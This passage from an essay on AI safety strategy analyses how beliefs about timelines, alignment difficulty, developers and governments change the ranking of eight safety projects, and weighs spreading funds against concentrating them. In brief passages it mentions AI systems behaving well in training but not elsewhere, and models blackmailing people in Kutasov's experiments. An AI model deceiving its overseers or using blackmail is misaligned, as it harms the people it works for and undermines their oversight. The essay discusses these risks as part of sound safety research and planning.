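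### Eight projects and five beliefs

The table shows which way each belief would move a project relative to the other seven. "Mixed" means the direction depends on the version of the project or on another belief.

| Project | AI arrives within about three years | Alignment is very hard, not moderately hard | Developers are careful only when forced | Governments will do little | Catastrophe comes fast and without warning |
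|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research for developers to adopt | Mixed | Down | Down | Up | Up |
| Outside tests of models | Up | Mixed | Mixed | Same | Up |
| Securing model weights | Down | Same | Same | Up | Up |
| Safety staff inside developers | Up | Down | Down | Up | Up |
| Campaign for a federal audit law | Down | Down | Up | Mixed | Down |
| Groundwork for an international agreement | Down | Up | Up | Down | Mixed |
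| Public advocacy for a slowdown | Mixed | Up | Up | Mixed | Down |
| Crisis plans | Up | Up | Up | Down | Down |

**Early arrival** of transformative AI favours work that pays off quickly. Outside tests, safety staff and crisis plans can help within months, whereas it usually takes years to secure a data centre against a foreign intelligence service, pass a federal law or negotiate an agreement. Alignment researchers can apply existing methods quickly, but new theory takes longer unless AI finishes it. Advocacy is slower than testing but may be faster than policy research. Dickens writes that researchers would ideally spend 10 to 20 years reaching a consensus on AI policy before anyone campaigned for it, but thinks transformative AI would probably arrive first.

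**If alignment is very hard**, research is less valuable because it probably won't finish, and safety staff are less valuable because they can gain only a few months for it. An audit law also achieves less if nobody knows what a safe model looks like. An agreement and a campaign for a slowdown move up because both buy time, and crisis plans move up because dangerous failures become more likely. Tests would let more misaligned models through, but they could also supply the evidence for a halt. Security stays about where it was, because theft matters less if even a model's owner can't control it, but a halt would need secure data centres.

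**Distrust of developers** lowers the ranking of research and staff jobs, which need the company's cooperation. Laws, agreements and public pressure can constrain a company from outside, and so can a crisis plan that lets an official order a shutdown. Tests help only if somebody can make the company act on the results. Security keeps its place in the ranking because it also serves the company's interests.

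**Doubt about governments** raises the ranking of projects companies can do alone, including alignment research, better security and hiring safety staff. It lowers the ranking of an agreement between governments and of crisis plans that officials would have to carry out. Outside testing keeps its place in the ranking because some companies already allow it without a law. The audit campaign may keep its value if people doubt only that the law will pass, but not if they also doubt that anyone would enforce it. The effect on advocacy depends on whether persuasion works on reluctant governments.

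**If a catastrophe would come fast and without warning**, safeguards have to be ready beforehand. Alignment methods, secure data centres and tests for hidden dangers move up the ranking, as do safety staff, who may be the only people able to notice the danger and react. Laws and public campaigns usually gain support after an incident, and most crisis plans would never be used without an earlier one. People who fear this kind of catastrophe have the most reason to want an international agreement, but governments have less reason to sign one if nothing has scared them first.

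The table shows whether each belief moves a project up or down but not how far, so it doesn't show which beliefs would close the gap between two particular projects. Each entry also assumes that the other beliefs stay fixed. For example, alignment research moves up if governments do little, because companies can use it without government action, but it loses most of that advantage if the companies can't be trusted either.

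Beliefs about AI timelines often determine which version of a project people would fund, such as one that uses an existing method or one that develops a new theory. Beliefs about developers and governments more often change how whole groups of projects rank, because they determine who people think would have to carry out the work.

### Robust or only vague

Outside testing is the only project in the table that no belief moves down the ranking, and people who disagree about much else support it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 experts who were divided over timelines and governance. They tended to doubt "red lines" (fixed limits that AI development must not cross) and preferred measures based on transparency. *Foundational Beliefs* (2026) also favours transparency rules because they would be useful in many possible futures,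 while a way to verify a pause treaty would be vital in some and irrelevant in others.

Some projects look robust only because their descriptions are vague. Dickens thinks writing legislation on existential risk looks good under many beliefs, but adds that a person's beliefs will affect which legislation they want. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard might draft a ban on training more capable models, while someone who expects gradual disempowerment might draft a tax. Both would support "writing legislation", but they might not want each other's bills to pass.

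The word "transparency" can obscure the same kind of disagreement. Plan A would have companies publish all their research, while the draft agreement for a halt would restrict some of it. Supporters of either proposal could sign a statement in favour of openness, yet disagree with each other about the rules for putting it into practice.

One way to test whether a belief changes a project's ranking is to describe the project in enough detail that a team could start next month, then ask people with opposing beliefs whether they would fund it. Independent testing of the models companies use internally should get fairly broad support, since METR already does it and both sides of the "normal technology" debate want independent auditors. Incident reporting should also get broad support. Crisis plans should get less, because people who expect a crisis to come without warning have little use for them.

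Even a concrete and robust project may never be anyone's best choice, because whatever someone believes, a more specialised project may be worth more. Dickens describes a trade-off between weak recommendations that are easy to agree with and strong ones that make sense only to people with particular beliefs. In the example above, suppose that q is 20% and that outside tests are worth 2.2 units however hard alignment is. The tests would never be the best choice, because the better of research and groundwork is always worth at least 2.5 units. If the tests were worth 3 units, they would be best whenever h was between 33% and 67%.

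### Moral values

Two people can expect exactly the same future and still disagree about what to fund, because they value outcomes differently. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) estimates the value of the future by multiplying two numbers:

- Surviving: the chance that humanity avoids losing nearly everything of value this century
- Flourishing: how good the future will be if humanity does avoid that, as a share of the best it could feasibly be

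In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses an 80% chance of survival and values a surviving future at 10% of the best feasible value. Removing the whole 20% risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

Someone with lower standards might consider the same expected future 90% as good as possible. For that person, removing the risk adds 18% and perfecting the future adds only 8%, so the order reverses without any change in beliefs about AI.

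Forethought adds that the worlds people save from catastrophe may be worse than average. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run. The future they saved is worth 1.9% of the best on average, about a fifth of the 10% they would have expected beforehand.

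MacAskill still doesn't conclude that improving the future comes first, mainly because it is unclear how much anyone can do to improve it. Forethought guesses that such work is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable.

Values probably affect the ranking of particular projects less than the ranking of these broad aims. One participant in *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* thought deciding which aim to prefer gave little practical guidance, because much of the work people do affects both. Securing model weights, for example, could prevent both a deadly attack and a coup by whoever stole the model. Values matter more in a choice between testing AI for dangerous abilities and studying who should control resources in space.

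Some disagreements that seem moral are about timelines. Dickens considers the welfare of AI systems and humanity's possible moral errors arguably as important as alignment, and much more neglected, but leaves them off the list of top projects. Dickens argues that if transformative AI can help solve these problems, starting now has little benefit, and if it can't, people probably won't solve them in time. Forethought agrees that such work looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away, but argues that some early decisions, such as who may own resources mined from asteroids, will set precedents. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree about this work because one expects human-level AI in 2027 and the other in 2035.

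### Neglectedness and personal skill

Dickens chose policy advocacy over technical research mainly because advocacy gets much less money. By a quick estimate, communication and other work to put safety ideas into practice receives less than 10% as much as research. The small number of full-time advocates in the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is consistent with that estimate. Someone who shared all of Dickens' beliefs about AI but expected new donors to fill the gap soon could reasonably choose technical research instead.

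Disputes about current neglectedness are easier to settle than disputes about the difficulty of alignment, because a list of budgets would resolve much of the disagreement. Future neglectedness is harder to judge. Forethought expects work on survival to attract more money as people realise they are in danger. It calculates from official US figures that Americans would collectively pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. It sees no comparable hidden demand for most work on improving the long-term future.

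A person's skills can make the best job for them different from the best project for the field. In the example above, when h is 80% and q is 20%, groundwork is worth 3.4 units and research 1.6. A researcher who is three times as productive as average at alignment would do 4.8 units of good by staying in alignment, and could still advise a donor to fund groundwork without contradicting themselves. Forethought thinks personal fit will often be the deciding factor in career choice.

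Published rankings can reflect what people know how to judge as well as what they believe. O'Brien and colleagues encouraged experts to rate only the research areas they knew. Dickens skipped technical research partly because other people were better placed to judge it, although Dickens had no background in policy either. The absence of alignment projects from Dickens' list is therefore only weak evidence that they do little good.

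### Beliefs that come as a package

People's beliefs about AI tend to be correlated, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible for a preference. In Field's survey, safety researchers differed from academics on several beliefs. The table gives each group's average agreement with each belief on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce human-level or better AI | 3.57 | 2.40 |
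| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 |

If the safety researchers also preferred different projects, the survey couldn't show whether that was because they expected advanced AI sooner, thought it harder to control or had more experience in safety work. The survey also included only about ten safety researchers.

Workplaces may help to create these packages of beliefs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* found that researchers at frontier developers regularly discuss whether AI could improve itself, and that their superiors encourage this, while academics are systematically sceptical. Company researchers see newer models than academics do, but they may also be repeating what their colleagues believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration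 on AI risk (FRI)* noted that one of the most informative questions for both concerned and sceptical participants was whether their peers would change their minds.

It can be misleading to separate the beliefs by changing one at a time and seeing whether the person's choice changes. Suppose Cara puts h at 80% and q at 50%, while Dan puts h at 20% and q at 15%. The same formulas give the following results for the possible combinations.

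| | q = 15% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| h = 20% | Research 3.4, groundwork 1.2 (Dan) | Research 3.4, groundwork 4.0 |
| h = 80% | Research 1.6, groundwork 2.55 | Research 1.6, groundwork 8.5 (Cara) |

Dan would switch to groundwork if he accepted either of Cara's beliefs, but Cara would switch away from it only if she accepted both of Dan's. So neither belief is a double crux, even though the two together fully explain why Cara and Dan disagree. Someone who questioned Cara about one belief at a time might wrongly conclude that neither mattered to her choice.

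The facts behind the beliefs can also be linked. For example, governments might be readier to sign an agreement if alignment were visibly hard. Suppose an agreement has a 30% chance of being feasible if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Groundwork then overtakes research at h = 41%, compared with 50% when the chance is 20% in both cases. If the dangers of hard alignment stayed hidden until late, the chances might instead be 10% if alignment is hard and 30% if it is easy, and groundwork would overtake research at h = 71%.

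The best way to separate the effects of these beliefs is to ask people to rank concrete projects under every combination of them, as in the table for Cara and Dan. People who hold unusual combinations also help. For example, if someone who thinks alignment is easy but distrusts developers still campaigns for a slowdown, the difficulty of alignment can't be their reason.

### The case for spreading effort

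Nobody knows which beliefs are right, so the whole field takes a risk if it depends on one set of them. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that if research teams work from different assumptions, some of the work may prove useless, but it is more likely that at least some of the teams will be right. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends testing each strategy against several possible futures, since few strategies will work in all of them.

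*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes a "depth-first" plan as a chain of steps that all have to work. Google's plan from April 2025, which the essay considers the best from any frontier developer, depends on at least eight conditions. For instance, AI has to improve without large jumps, tests have to reveal dangerous abilities, and Google has to spend enough of its computing power on alignment research instead of something more profitable. Even if each condition had a 90% chance of holding, eight independent conditions would all hold only 43% of the time.

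A "breadth-first" plan adds actions that still work when others fail. If three independent approaches each had a 30% chance of preventing a catastrophe, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would succeed.

That benefit depends on the approaches failing for different reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, ten are no better than one. A less reliable safeguard can therefore be the better one to add. If the first safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding a second that fails in the same cases leaves the total risk at 10%. Adding one that fails half the time, but independently, cuts it to 5%.

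Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment methods with seven ways they could fail. The cheapest methods, including training on human feedback or on another AI's feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven methods could fail if the AI learned to behave well in training but not elsewhere. The exception was "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable future. The comparison rests on the researchers' judgement, which they call exploratory, rather than on experiments.

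Most of the five beliefs affect the value of alignment research and safety staff in the same way, so a funder who splits money between them gets little diversification. For example, both would lose much of their value if developers proved untrustworthy. Groundwork for an international agreement does well in many of the cases where safety staff do badly, so funding it alongside safety staff is a much better hedge.

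### The case for concentrating it

Uncertainty alone is not a reason for a small funder to split a grant. Suppose the funder estimates, after accounting for uncertainty, that the whole grant would produce 2.8 units of value if it went to research and 2.2 if it went to groundwork. If returns don't diminish, giving half to each would produce an expected 2.5 units, less than giving everything to research.

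Diminishing returns change this. If returns in each project followed a square root, so that a quarter of the money did half of the good, the best split would give about 62% to research and 38% to groundwork and produce about 3.6 units. A $1 million grant to a large field is too small to affect returns much, so a small donor can usually pick one project, but a funder with $1 billion can't. Some projects also need a minimum sum, because half the money needed for an inspection device may produce no device.

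Projects can also interfere with each other. A group that campaigns against a company may lose the access it needs to test that company's models, so it may be better to leave the two jobs to separate organisations. Some cheap ideas would hardly interfere with any other strategy. For example, one reader of *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* suggested publishing many stories about well-behaved AIs for future models to learn from. Such stories were part of the training that reduced blackmail in Kutasov's experiments.

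A different argument is that people should concentrate on the futures they can influence, even if those futures are unlikely. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* gives the example of someone who thought a disastrous AI race was the most likely outcome but saw little chance of affecting it, and so looked into biological risks instead. This person gave those risks a probability of only a few per cent, but they seemed easier to influence. They proved less tractable than hoped. The advice is sound if people assess their influence over each future as carefully as its probability, but a guess about influence in an unlikely future can easily be wrong.

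Small funders can specialise safely only if other funders cover what they leave out. If funders all read the same forecasts and talk to the same people, they may all judge the same project best and leave the field exposed to a single mistaken belief. Coefficient Giving, as the largest funder, has the least reason to assume that others will fund what it leaves out.
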